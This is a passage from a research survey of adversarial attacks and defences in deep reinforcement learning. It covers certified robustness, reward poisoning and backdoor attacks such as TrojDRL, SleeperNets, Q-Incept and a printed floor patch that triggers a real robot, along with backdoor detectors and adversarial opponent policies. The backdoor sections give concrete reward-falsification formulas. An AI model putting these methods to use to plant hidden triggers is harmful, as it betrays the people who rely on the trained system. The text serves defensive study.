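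WocaR's poor results call for some caution, because Andam and colleagues ran each method without the extra penalties that earlier work had added to it, and a comparison by the inventors of one of the methods rarely settles the matter. The returns under attack in Walker2d also varied widely around the reported figures. The drop in the penalty's Walker2d result is harder to dismiss, since the 2021 study had tested a penalised policy against hundreds of attackers and it still scored 2,908 points. The two studies trained their policies differently, so the number of attackers may not explain all of the drop.

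### The cost in ordinary performance

Most deployed systems will rarely be attacked, so a defence that lowers their normal performance is hard to justify. Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with training against the strongest attacker. Without an attack, the policies trained against the attacker had returns 32% to 72% lower. On HalfCheetah, the return without an attack fell from 5,048 to 1,412, while the worst return under attack rose from −213 to 1,079.

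According to their theory, robust training should not reduce performance, because the ordinary optimal policy is also the most robust one. They attribute the gap to how networks learn. Policy-gradient training improves the policy in small steps and stops where no small step helps. A very strong attacker punishes almost any attempt to move faster or take a risk, which creates many more places where training gets stuck. The policies found there are hard to harm but achieve little.

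Li and colleagues' remedy, BARPO, adjusts the attacker's strength during training so that the agent can still reach better policies. They report that it consistently beats plain training against the strongest attacker.

Their experiments don't show whether the lost performance is only a failure of optimisation. The theory covers attacks that never change the best action, and nobody has checked that changes of up to 0.15 to every input of a running robot meet this condition. If they don't, some of the lost performance is a reasonable result of caution, as when a driver slows down in fog.

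But robust training does not always cause a loss of 32% to 72%. In the 2021 study, policies trained by ATLA with memory and the penalty lost 6% on Ant, 13% on HalfCheetah, 14% on Walker2d and nothing on Hopper. Robust training improved results on some tasks where ordinary training had done badly, such as Humanoid.

### Proofs instead of tests

A high score under attack shows only that the attacks tried so far have failed. A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget can alter a policy's action or push its return below a stated level.

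The last column of the Atari table gives the share of individual actions that were certified, meaning that no attack within 1/255 per pixel could change them. In Pong, every action in the test episodes was certified, so such an attack could not have changed the games, and the score of 21 was guaranteed. If the share is below 100%, the score is not guaranteed, because one changed action can lead to states that nobody has checked. Zhang and colleagues concluded that this method cannot guarantee a return for most tasks.

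Later certificates rely on smoothing, which means adding random noise to the observations on purpose. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, describe several of them. CROP, from 2022, averages the Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation. These averages change slowly as the observation changes, so the favourite action is safe as long as its lead is large enough. If q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the action cannot change within a distance of

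(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to one observation.

For example, with σ = 0.1 and averages of 0.6 and 0.4, the action is safe up to a distance of 0.025. Changing all 28,224 values of an Atari input by 0.001 already gives a distance of 0.168. With the same averages, covering a change of 1/255 in every value would require a σ of about 2.6, and noise that large would obscure an image whose pixel values range from 0 to 1. These certificates are therefore more useful for policies with few inputs. CROP also computes lower bounds on the return of a whole episode, either by sampling noisy episodes or by working through the action changes an attacker could cause.

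Policy smoothing, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2021, certifies the total reward directly. The attacker has one budget ε for the whole episode and may divide it between steps as the game unfolds. Kumar and colleagues proved that such an attacker can do no more than one who spends everything on a single number at the first step. If the noisy policy succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks, its probability of success under attack is then at least

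Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

A policy that succeeds in 95% of episodes with noise of σ = 0.2 is guaranteed to succeed in at least 74% at ε = 0.2, but only 36% at ε = 0.4. In a task with four observed numbers and 200 steps, an attacker who spreads a budget of ε = 0.2 equally can change each number by only 0.007 at each step. The guarantee also applies only to the noisy policy, which may perform worse than the original.

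These certificates concern averages, which can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang instead certify the quantity

(1/β) · log E[exp(β · G)],

where G is the return and a negative β expresses aversion to risk. For small β, it is roughly the average return minus a deduction for its variance. A policy that always earns 100 is worth 100 on this measure. One that earns 50 or 150 with equal chance is worth only about 78 when β = −0.02, although its average is the same.

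Their budget also covers the whole episode, and it can be measured in any common norm except the maximum norm, which limits each value separately and is used in most Atari and robot experiments. They found that training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified level, especially at large budgets, but too much made the policies so cautious that the level fell again.

### Changes outside the budget

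A certificate doesn't cover changes larger than its budget, even ones that look harmless. Ezgi Korkmaz based a criticism on this limit in her 2023 paper *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*. She altered Atari screens in ways that don't depend on the victim's network, such as changing brightness and contrast, blurring the picture or rotating it slightly. These changes also made policies fail, and policies with certified adversarial training were less robust to them than ordinary ones.

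The certificates are still correct, because they cover only changes within the budget of 1/255 per pixel. A slight rotation can turn a pixel at an edge from black to white, a change of up to 255 times that budget. The criticism applies to the wider claim that such training makes a policy robust in general. A real robot's camera will encounter changes of light and angle far more often than a calculated attack, so a defence that makes the policy more robust to attacks but less robust to these changes could make the robot less safe.

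### Detecting altered observations

A designer can check a policy's observations for signs of tampering instead of changing the policy itself. The system then also needs a safe way to respond when it detects tampering. In 2018, Aaron Havens and colleagues proposed a scheme in which a master agent looks for signs of an attacker and switches between several policies.

Mohan and colleagues tested a simpler detector in their benchmark of landing and motorway driving. It compares each observation with recent ones and replaces a suspicious one with the last that looked normal. For the DQN lander, the detector reduced the return far more than the single-step attack did. Under that attack, the policy kept 79% of its normal return without a defence, but its return fell to about −200% of normal with the detector. A motorway policy trained with SAC (soft actor-critic, a method for continuous controls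 such as steering) lost nothing under attack without the detector, but kept only about 16% of its return with it.

A likely reason is that unusual observations are often important. A landing leg touches the ground only at the end of a flight, and a policy that receives an old observation in place of the one showing contact may keep firing its engines. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of observations also interferes about ten times in an episode of 1,000 steps, even when nobody is attacking.

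Averaging the last three observations was gentler. With it, an SAC policy in the landing task kept 75% of its return under the many-step attack, up from 59%. On the motorway, averaging cut the SAC policy's return almost in half, perhaps because the averaged positions of other cars were out of date.

Even the successful results may overstate how well the defences work, because the benchmark computed each attack on the policy alone and applied the defence afterwards. An attacker who knows about the averaging or the detector can look for changes that still work after averaging or that the detector misses.

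## From 2019: poisoned training and hidden triggers

The defences described so far assume that the agent's experience during training is genuine. An attacker who can alter the observations or rewards an agent learns from can influence the finished policy, and may not need access to the agent's software afterwards.

An agent has little protection against a changed reward because it has no right answers to check it against. The false reward also spreads to earlier states through the Bellman equation. With γ = 0.99, a false bonus of 10 points can add about 9 points to the value of a state ten steps before it. The agent then returns to the states that lead to the bonus and gathers more experience there.

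Several people could get this kind of access. An intruder might break into the computer on which the agent trains. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) point out that many users depend on policies trained by larger organisations, where a malicious employee could change the rewards. (People who supply feedback for training language models have a similar opportunity.)

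Attackers may want the agent to learn a policy of their choice and follow it all the time. Or they may want a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the agent observes a signal they chose, called the trigger.

### Making an agent learn a chosen policy

Behzadan and Munir anticipated these attacks in 2017, when they altered the screens that a deep Q-network received while it was still learning a game, to steer it towards the attacker's policy. Their attacker did not know the network's weights, so it computed the changes on a separately trained copy and relied on them transferring to the target network.

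In 2019, Yuzhe Ma and colleagues treated poisoning as an optimisation problem. Their victim learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, and the attacker looks for the smallest change to the recorded rewards that makes the target policy π† the best one:

minimise |r′ − r| such that Q′(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q′(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a.

Here r′ stands for the altered rewards, Q′ for the Q-values they produce, and ε for a safety margin, not a perturbation budget. If the victim stores its Q-values in a table, the problem is convex, so a computer can reliably find the smallest change to the rewards that works. In 2020, Amin Rakhsha and colleagues extended the idea to attackers who change how the environment responds to actions, and to agents that are still exploring.

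For example, suppose a warehouse robot repeatedly chooses between route A, which gives a reward of 1 per trip, and route B, which gives 0.8. Both bring the robot back to the same place, so the choice doesn't affect later rewards and the Q-values differ by 0.2. To make the robot prefer B by 0.1, an attacker has to shift this difference by 0.3. If the size of an attack is the square root of the summed squared changes to the rewards, the smallest attack lowers A's reward to 0.85 and raises B's to 0.95, for a size of 0.21. Changing only one of the rewards would take an attack of size 0.3. An attacker who can't alter the rewards could instead block route A on 30% of trips, which lowers its average reward to 0.7.

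Like reward hacking, this weakness comes from learning by reward and doesn't require a neural network. Ma and Rakhsha mainly analysed learners without one.

The attacker has to change rewards by a larger amount when actions have lasting consequences. Suppose a robot stands at a gate. If it leaves, the episode ends and it receives no reward. If it enters, it reaches a room that gives 1 point per step forever. With γ = 0.99, leaving is worth 0 and entering is worth 99. To make leaving the better choice, an attacker who can change only the rewards at the gate has to shift the difference between the two actions' rewards by more than 99 points, although no genuine reward exceeds 1.

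The owner can also easily spot a policy that always behaves badly by running it and looking at the score, but a backdoor avoids such easy detection.

### The first backdoors in game-playing agents

Researchers had already planted backdoors in image classifiers, and *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) showed that attackers could also plant them in reinforcement learning policies. The attacker, who has access to the training process, adds a trigger to a few observations and changes the rewards for those steps. When the trigger is present, the agent receives +1 for taking the attacker's target action and −1 for any other action. In a stronger version, the attacker also overrides some of the agent's actions during training.

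Altering as little as 0.025% of the training data, or one step in 4,000, was enough to plant a trigger. The policies performed almost exactly like those trained on unaltered data until the trigger appeared, at which point their performance collapsed, whether the attacker wanted one particular action or just bad play. So few examples probably suffice partly because the trigger never appears in the unaltered data, so nothing else the agent learns contradicts them.

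### Why a fixed bonus can fail

Fixed rewards of +1 for the target action and −1 for other actions work in some Atari games but not everywhere. If the trigger appears at the gate and the target action is to leave, leaving earns 1 point. Entering gives a reward of −1 but leads to 99 points, for a total of 98, so the agent ignores the trigger. The attacker would need a bonus and a penalty of more than 49.5 each.

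Large bonuses can change how the agent does its normal task. If the trigger appears in one out of every 100 training steps and obeying it adds a bonus of 50 points, each additional step raises the agent's expected reward by 0.5 points, so it may learn to take a longer route even when no trigger is present. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved that for any fixed bonus and any share of altered steps, there are environments in which the agent disobeys the trigger and others in which it learns to do its normal task badly.

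Their own attack adjusts each false reward to what follows. In a triggered state, the agent receives

r′ = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′),

where a⁺ is the target action and 1[a = a⁺] equals 1 if the agent took it and 0 otherwise. The learning algorithm adds γV(s′) for the future as usual, and the two terms cancel. The target action is therefore worth 1 and every other action 0, whatever happens next. At the gate, entering earns a false reward of −99, which exactly offsets the value of the room.

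The attacker also corrects the reward of the preceding step by γ times the difference in value between the ordinary state and the triggered one. This keeps the bonus from influencing what the agent does at other times. Potential-based reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged through a similar cancellation.

Rathbun and colleagues proved that under this scheme, every policy has the same value in an ordinary state as it would without the attack. In a triggered state, a policy's value equals the probability that it takes the target action. A policy that is optimal under the false rewards therefore does its normal task optimally and always takes the target action when the trigger is present.

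The proofs assume that the trigger never occurs naturally, that the attacker knows V, and that training finds an optimal policy. In practice, the attacker waits until an episode ends, estimates V from the rewards that followed, and alters the records before the agent learns from them.

The table compares SleeperNets with the version of TrojDRL that doesn't override actions. To measure success, the researchers added the trigger to every observation of a normal episode and calculated how often the agent would choose the target action. Normal return is a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's return, capped at 100. The agents trained with PPO, and each figure is an average over three runs.

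| Environment | SleeperNets, success | SleeperNets, normal return | TrojDRL, success | TrojDRL, normal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Q*bert | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Robot car with obstacles | 100% | 96.5% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Car racing | 100% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Merging on a motorway | 100% | 99.0% | 57.2% | 91.4% |

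The attackers could alter at most 0.5% of the steps, and far fewer in some environments. The comparison somewhat favours SleeperNets, because the researchers tried six settings for their own attack but only two for TrojDRL, then reported the best result for each attack. Their car racing results still support the theory. SleeperNets succeeded at least 97% of the time with the full subtraction of future value, but only about 23% of the time without it.

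A high success rate doesn't always mean serious harm. The attack on the trading agent aimed to make it bet everything against Bitcoin, but the agent could reverse the bet the next day.

### Keeping false rewards within the normal range

A reward of −99 stands out where genuine rewards are 0 or 1. In Q*bert, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards as low as −5 and as high as 6. A simple check for values outside the normal range would detect these rewards. Many training programs also clip or rescale rewards, which removes much of the attacker's influence.

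Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, showed that these precautions are not enough. Their attack keeps rewards within the range seen so far and falsifies the record of the agent's actions.

At the gate, an attacker limited to rewards between 0 and 1 can give a reward of at most 1 for leaving, while entering is worth 99. Forcing the agent to leave during training doesn't help, because the agent then experiences the poor outcome. In an inception attack, the agent enters the room as usual, and the attacker then changes the record to show that the trigger was present and that the agent left. Leaving now appears to have led to the room, so the agent values it at 1 + 99 = 100, compared with 99 for entering. When the trigger appears in real use, the agent leaves and gets nothing.

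Rathbun and colleagues proved that, if the attacker knows the best action in each state, this method makes the target action optimal in every triggered state without changing which policies are best for the normal task. Their practical version, Q-Incept, estimates the best action by training its own deep Q-network on the victim's experience.

The table shows success rates over five training runs, with all three attacks restricted to the normal range of rewards.

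| Environment | Steps altered, at most | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Robot car with obstacles | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Defending a computer network | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Merging on a motorway | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

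The falsified actions were essential. In the network-defence task, the success rate fell from 93% to below 5% without them.

Breakout was by far the easiest environment to poison, probably because a player can often stand still for several steps without losing anything. Many of the earlier tests used Breakout, so they may have made backdoors look easier to plant than they generally are. The design of a task can offer some protection. Merging on a motorway was much harder to poison because all its rewards are positive, so the attacker can't penalise the agent for failing to take the chosen action, and because a crash ends the episode.

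Q-Incept was sometimes easier to notice than SleeperNets. In Pacman, with 0.1% of steps altered, agents poisoned by Q-Incept scored 457 on average in normal play, compared with 585 for SleeperNets. It also requires more access, because the attacker has to rewrite stored actions as well as observations and rewards.

### A printed patch on the floor

In the simulated tests, the attacker could place the trigger exactly where they wanted in the observation. A real robot often combines several sensors, and an attacker may control the input to only one of them.

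In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. Its policy received an 84 by 84 pixel camera image and 36 distance readings from a laser scanner (LiDAR). The robot had to reach a goal in a room with fixed obstacles. The attacker could put a printed patch on the floor that was visible to the camera but did not change the laser readings.

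The same patch can appear with many different laser readings, so a policy trained on one fixed pattern may fail to respond to it in a new situation. The researchers instead trained an image-generating model to produce a range of patches, and varied their size, brightness and contrast during training. They added patches only at the 5% of steps where the outcome differed most from the critic's prediction. They trained in a simulator and tested on the real robot.

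The table also includes BadRL, an attack from 2023 that poisons only the steps where the target action would do the most harm. "Goal reached" is the share of trials without a patch in which the robot arrived safely. "Patch obeyed" is the share of trials with a patch in which the robot carried out the attacker's command, such as turning right or driving towards an obstacle.

| Attack | PPO, goal reached | PPO, patch obeyed | TRPO, goal reached | TRPO, patch obeyed |
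|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| Varied patches | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

With a single fixed patch, the new attack's success rate on the PPO policy fell from 83.5% to 43.4%. SleeperNets had reached 100% in simulation but did worst on the robot. The earlier SleeperNets tests used agents that choose from a list of actions, while this robot sets its speed and turning rate on continuous scales, which may explain part of the drop.

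The comparison with older attacks is not entirely fair. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can alter only a small share of the training data, but their method also adds a separate training step that pushes the policy directly towards the target command whenever a patch appears, which would require control over the training program. They also don't report the number of trials, so the smaller differences in the table may mean little.

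Still, the experiment shows that a backdoor can work outside a simulator. The 2017 attacks on Atari-playing networks required someone to overwrite the input during play. Here the attacker needs access during training, but afterwards only has to put a sheet of paper in the right place.

### Defences against backdoors

Isolating training computers would make all these attacks harder, and Rathbun and colleagues recommend it in both of their papers. Isolation doesn't help a user who receives a finished policy from a supplier they can't fully trust. The user can test the policy, but ordinary tests won't reveal a backdoor unless the trigger happens to appear.

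One option is to clean the observations before they reach the policy. In 2022, Bharti and colleagues proposed a method that collects clean observations, finds the main ways in which they vary, and removes everything else from new observations. Its guarantee covers only triggers that lie outside this normal variation. The method removed one such trigger, a white square in the corner of the Breakout screen.

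Vyas and colleagues tried a less conspicuous trigger in the same game, a missing tile in the wall. The rules of Breakout make that particular gap practically impossible, but the picture looks normal. The cleaning method did not remove the trigger, and the agent continued to misbehave. The method's calculation also took several days, longer than training the agent.

Rathbun and colleagues found another weakness when they tested the method against Q-Incept in Q*bert. Cleaning reduced the success of an ordinary trigger to 18% while the agent kept a high score, but it left visible traces of the trigger on the screen. When the researchers trained an agent to respond to those traces, every setting of the defence either let the attack succeed or ruined the agent's play.

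A defender can also search the network itself for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, a method developed for image classifiers, looks for an unusually small pattern that pushes many different inputs towards the same label. In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested it on policies for four control tasks, including Hopper, and it found none of the triggers they had planted. Kiourti and colleagues had also reported that defences made for classifiers did not work well on policies. One possible difficulty is that a small change in a single input, such as the speed of a joint, may require a different action even when there is no trigger.

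Vyas and colleagues examined the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce in response to an observation. Their agent had to cross a grid while avoiding squares of lava, and the trigger was a rare arrangement of those squares. Both the poisoned agent and an unpoisoned one completed about 95% of the episodes that had no trigger. Some units in the poisoned network responded differently when the trigger was visible than when the goal was visible.

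The detector needs no knowledge of the trigger. The researchers recorded the activations of 64 units over 10,000 clean episodes to find each unit's normal range. The detector counts how many activations fall outside these ranges and raises an alarm if there are too many. The best version, which treated the lowest and highest 2% of values as abnormal, caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of the clean ones.

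Those numbers are promising for a method that needs so little compute, but they come from a single small grid world, and the researchers picked the best of nine detectors after trying 80 alarm thresholds for each. They did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it. An attacker who controls training could try to keep the activations within their normal ranges when the trigger appears.

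If one episode in 10,000 contains a trigger, a detector with these error rates would raise about 300 false alarms for each correct one. The test also labelled whole episodes, but a car would need the warning before it acts, early enough to hand control to a human driver.

In games between two agents, the trigger can be an opponent's moves, which a filter cannot remove from an observation as it might remove an object or pattern. According to Vyas and colleagues, one such attack lowered the victim's win rate from 37% to 17%. A defence called PolicyCleanse searches for these triggers by training an opponent to provoke the hidden behaviour, and then retrains the victim against it. The search takes a lot of computation, and Vyas and colleagues consider it too specific to competitive games to be widely useful.

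## From 2019: opponents that win by behaving strangely

An opponent can defeat a policy without tampering with its training or input. In a competitive game, each player sees what the other does, so an attacker can, just by playing, lead the policy into situations it handles badly. People did this to game-playing programs before researchers trained neural networks to do it.

### Tricks that human players found

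Dota 2 is a computer game in which two teams, usually of five players, attack each other's bases. In August 2017, OpenAI presented a program for the one-against-one version that had learned mostly by self-play. It beat several leading professionals, but one of them, Pajkatt, won a game against it by buying a magic wand, an item that restores health, unusually early. He lured the program into a fight and then healed himself. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the program was generally very good at judging who would win a fight but had never faced anyone with an early wand. OpenAI added this purchase to the options available in training. Three days later, the improved program won 6–0 against Sumail, the top one-against-one player, who called it unbeatable.

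OpenAI then invited players at a tournament to beat the program by any means they liked. In more than 1,000 games, they found three methods that worked:

- Some players got newly created computer-controlled soldiers to chase them. Eventually dozens of soldiers were following the player around the map, and the program's tower gradually wore down and fell.
- Others bought two items that made them much faster than the program at the start. They used the extra speed to kill its character early, and then needed only one more kill.
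- A few very skilled players killed its character at the start by landing three to five spells in quick succession.

OpenAI explained that situations very different from those in training could still confuse the program. It expected to fix these weaknesses in the same way as the early wand, but that remedy works only after somebody has found the trick. Self-play had corrected another weakness without such help. In the same week, the program learned to bait its opponent into attacking too eagerly by taking damage early in the game. Further self-play taught it not to fall for this tactic, because its own copies kept using it. Self-play had not prepared it for an early wand because none of its copies had ever bought one.

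OpenAI's next program, OpenAI Five, played the five-against-five game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it trained for ten months, playing 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. A few days later, OpenAI (2019) opened it to the public for four days to find out how exploitable it was.

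OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, which OpenAI counted as wins, but it still won 99.0% of the rest. It lost 42 games to 29 teams. One team beat it ten times in a row. An evenly matched team would do that only about once in 1,000 attempts, so this team had probably found a real weakness.

ONE Esports reported that the team consistently used split-pushing, which means spreading out to attack several places at once. This avoids the large group battles that OpenAI Five relied on heavily. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* noted that OpenAI had switched off the program's learning for the event, so it could not adapt and teams could repeat whatever had worked. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats hand-written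 programs. OpenAI had already decided to retire the program from competition.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) introduced a program for StarCraft II, a game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. In its first matches, AlphaStar won all ten games against two professionals, TLO and MaNa. MaNa then won a live rematch. He scouted carefully, saw that AlphaStar was building mostly one type of unit, the Stalker, and defeated it with an army of Immortals. Some viewers thought his use of a flying troop transport had also disrupted the program's plans. NDTV reported that he had faced a prototype that had trained for only seven days and saw the game through a camera view like a human player's, whereas earlier versions could see the whole map at once. These handicaps may explain his win as much as his strategy does.

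DeepMind then built the search for weaknesses into training. The next version of AlphaStar began by imitating human players and then trained in a league of programs, some of which existed only to find flaws in the others. Zihan Ding describes three types of program in his 2026 thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*. The main agents play against themselves and all earlier members of the league. Main exploiters train only to beat the main agents, and league exploiters train against all earlier members. When an exploiter finds a weakness, the main agents face that exploiter in training and can learn to counter it. This version reached Grandmaster, the highest rank on the game's public servers.

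### The victim as part of the environment

Human players find weaknesses by trial, observation and luck. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to find them instead. The 2017 attacks on Atari-playing agents altered the victim's input directly, but this attacker can only control an opponent in the same environment. The researchers compare the attacker to a pedestrian, who can change what a self-driving car sees by moving but cannot alter single pixels or make a building disappear.

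They also assume that the victim has stopped learning, which is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally test a policy and then freeze it. As in the attacks on observations that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the fixed victim then works like part of the environment. Here, though, the attacker makes a move of its own, a, instead of showing the victim a false state, and the next state depends on both a and the victim's action b:

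p̂(s′|s, a) = Σ π(b|s) · p(s′|s, a, b),

where π is the victim's policy and the sum runs over b. The two-player game has become an ordinary learning problem for the attacker, who can solve it by playing against the victim many times, without knowing its weights.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose the victim plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win counts 1 point and a loss −1, an attacker who always plays paper averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points per game. No attacker can average more than 0 against a perfect player, so the victim's exploitability is 0.25. An attacker can learn to play paper without understanding the game, by noticing that it scores best. Always playing paper is the best strategy against this victim but a terrible one in general, because it loses every game to an opponent who always plays scissors.

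Exploiting a fixed policy can also be much simpler than training a strong one. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a program for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, that learned by self-play, so its opponent kept changing. The opponents trained against frozen versions of the program could be small deep Q-networks, because each faced an environment that stayed the same.

### The blocker that never stands up

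Gleave and colleagues used four games between simulated robots in MuJoCo, with victims that another group had trained and published. Each robot observes the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints.

- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line, and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it.
- In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal.
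- In Sumo Humans, two humanoids in a round arena each try to remain standing after the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants has the same aim, but the robots have four legs.

The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, which should have prepared them for a variety of opponents. The adversaries trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victims, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They received a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw, with no hints about how to play.

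In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker learned to fall to the ground and stay there in a contorted position. The runner still usually failed to reach the line, often falling over without any contact. The adversary won 86% of games this way, while a normal blocker, which stands and tries to obstruct the runner, won 47%. The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend also stayed on the ground, and it beat most of its victims more often than a normal opponent did.

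In Sumo Humans, a robot that falls over loses, so the adversary instead knelt in a stable position in the middle of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The same approach won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than normal opponents did. A rule change also helped the adversary. In the original game, a robot that fell before its opponent had touched it got a draw, but Gleave and colleagues changed this to a loss so that attacks without contact could win.

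### Why the adversaries win

To check whether a robot lying on the track was simply an obstacle, Gleave and colleagues tested a runner that could not see its opponent. They replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position and left the rest of the policy unchanged. The table gives the share of games that each blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner that sees the blocker | Runner that doesn't |
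|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Against a normal blocker, the runner did much worse when it couldn't see its opponent. Against the adversary, the blinded runner won 99% of games. The adversary's body was in the same place and followed the same policy as when the runner could see, so it can't have been winning by blocking the way. It had won because of how the runner reacted to seeing it. An ideal reasoner never does worse on average with extra information, because it can ignore what it doesn't need, but this runner had not learned to ignore an opponent that posed no threat.

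Another possibility is that the runner fails whenever its opponent does something unfamiliar. To test this, Gleave and colleagues tried one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move its joints. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in the sumo games, although the victims had presumably met few opponents like them. Being unfamiliar was therefore not enough, and the adversary had to find particular positions that made the victim fail. The evidence from Kick and Defend is weaker, because the random and motionless goalkeepers won as many as 30% to 50% of games there, so an adversary may not need to deceive the kicker much to win.

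The adversary's successful positions are a little like the carefully chosen pixel changes that fool an Atari-playing agent, since similarly strange random changes do far less harm. But the adversary has less control, because it can change only the part of its opponent's observation that describes the adversary's own body, and only by moving in ways the simulator's physics allows.

Gleave and colleagues expected attacks to work better when the adversary controls more of what the victim sees. The victim observes 24 numbers describing its opponent's joints in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants, and the adversary did win far less often in Sumo Ants. By the linear argument for image classifiers, however, going from 15 to 24 inputs would raise the largest possible shift by only 60%. The robots also differ in other ways. For example, a four-legged body is harder to topple than a two-legged one, so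 a mistake should be less likely to make the victim fall. An experiment that changed only the number of visible joints would be a better test.

They also recorded the activations of 128 units in the victims' networks at each time step. To estimate how likely any new set of activations is, they fitted a statistical model to the activations from 20,000 steps of play against a normal opponent. Play against the adversary produced the least likely activations, and these varied more from step to step than those in normal play.

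However, the random opponent produced activations almost as unlikely, and it hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend. Unusual activations therefore accompany these defeats but don't explain them. In Sumo Humans, other normal opponents also produced activations as unlikely as those from random movement, so a detector that looked for abnormal activations, like the one Vyas and colleagues built for backdoors, could flag an unfamiliar but normal opponent as an attacker.

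### Retraining against one adversary

The obvious defence is to train the victim further against the adversary that beats it. When Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner in You Shall Not Pass, the adversary's share of wins dropped to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. They then trained another runner against both blockers, choosing one at random for each game. This runner learned to beat the adversary and kept more of its ordinary skill, though the normal blocker won 57% of games, about ten percentage points more than against the original runner.

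Gleave and colleagues then froze each of the two retrained runners and trained a new adversary against it. Each new adversary won at least as often as the first adversary had against the original runner. The new adversaries also beat the original runner, although they had not trained against it.

The new adversaries still lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner up, whereas the first adversary had made it fall without touching it. Retraining seems to have removed at least some of the confusion and forced the attacker to find a more physical method. For this reason, Gleave and colleagues thought the defence was worth trying on a larger scale, with new adversaries continually joining the training and each one training against a fixed opponent for long enough to find its weaknesses. AlphaStar's league works in much the same way. Retraining a few times gives no reason to think that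 all the weaknesses are gone.

### Circles with no best player

People who compare players often assume that skill is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs, so games like these appear to be transitive. The results from You Shall Not Pass form a circle instead:

- the adversary beats the ordinary runner in 86% of games;
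- the ordinary runner beats the normal blocker in 53%;
- the normal blocker beats the runner that can't see it in 78%;
- the runner that can't see beats the adversary in 99%.

No ranking of these four policies agrees with all four results. A rating system such as Elo gives each player one number and predicts that the player with the higher number will win, so it would get at least one of the results wrong.

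Self-play can go wrong in such a game. Suppose a program plays mostly rock. Training against itself teaches it to play paper, then scissors to beat paper, and then rock again. Every version beats the one before it, so training appears to work, but the program gets no closer to the mixture that nobody can exploit. Playing against a pool of old versions helps, because the pool soon contains all three moves and a program that neglects one will lose games.

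A pool helps only with strategies that are already in it. The robot runners trained against old blockers that had learned to stand and obstruct. A blocker that already stands well would have to change its behaviour a great deal to discover that lying down wins, and small steps in that direction would mostly make it lose. In game theory, two players are in a Nash equilibrium if neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Self-play with small updates may reach only a local equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing a little. Gleave and colleagues point out that an adversary can break such an equilibrium because it starts from random weights and can learn a completely different style.

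### Measuring exploitability

Researchers can also use the attack to measure how exploitable a policy is. They freeze the policy, train an opponent against it and record how much the opponent wins. A better opponent might exist, so the result is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability.

McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026), in *FootsiesGym*, made such measurements in Footsies, a simple fighting game where one hit with a special attack wins the round. Attacks, blocks and movements counter one another much as in rock-paper-scissors, so a player who always does the same thing is easy to beat. They trained policies for 25 million steps with four methods, repeating each method five times, and then trained three exploiters against every finished policy. Policies from all four methods rarely beat their exploiters.

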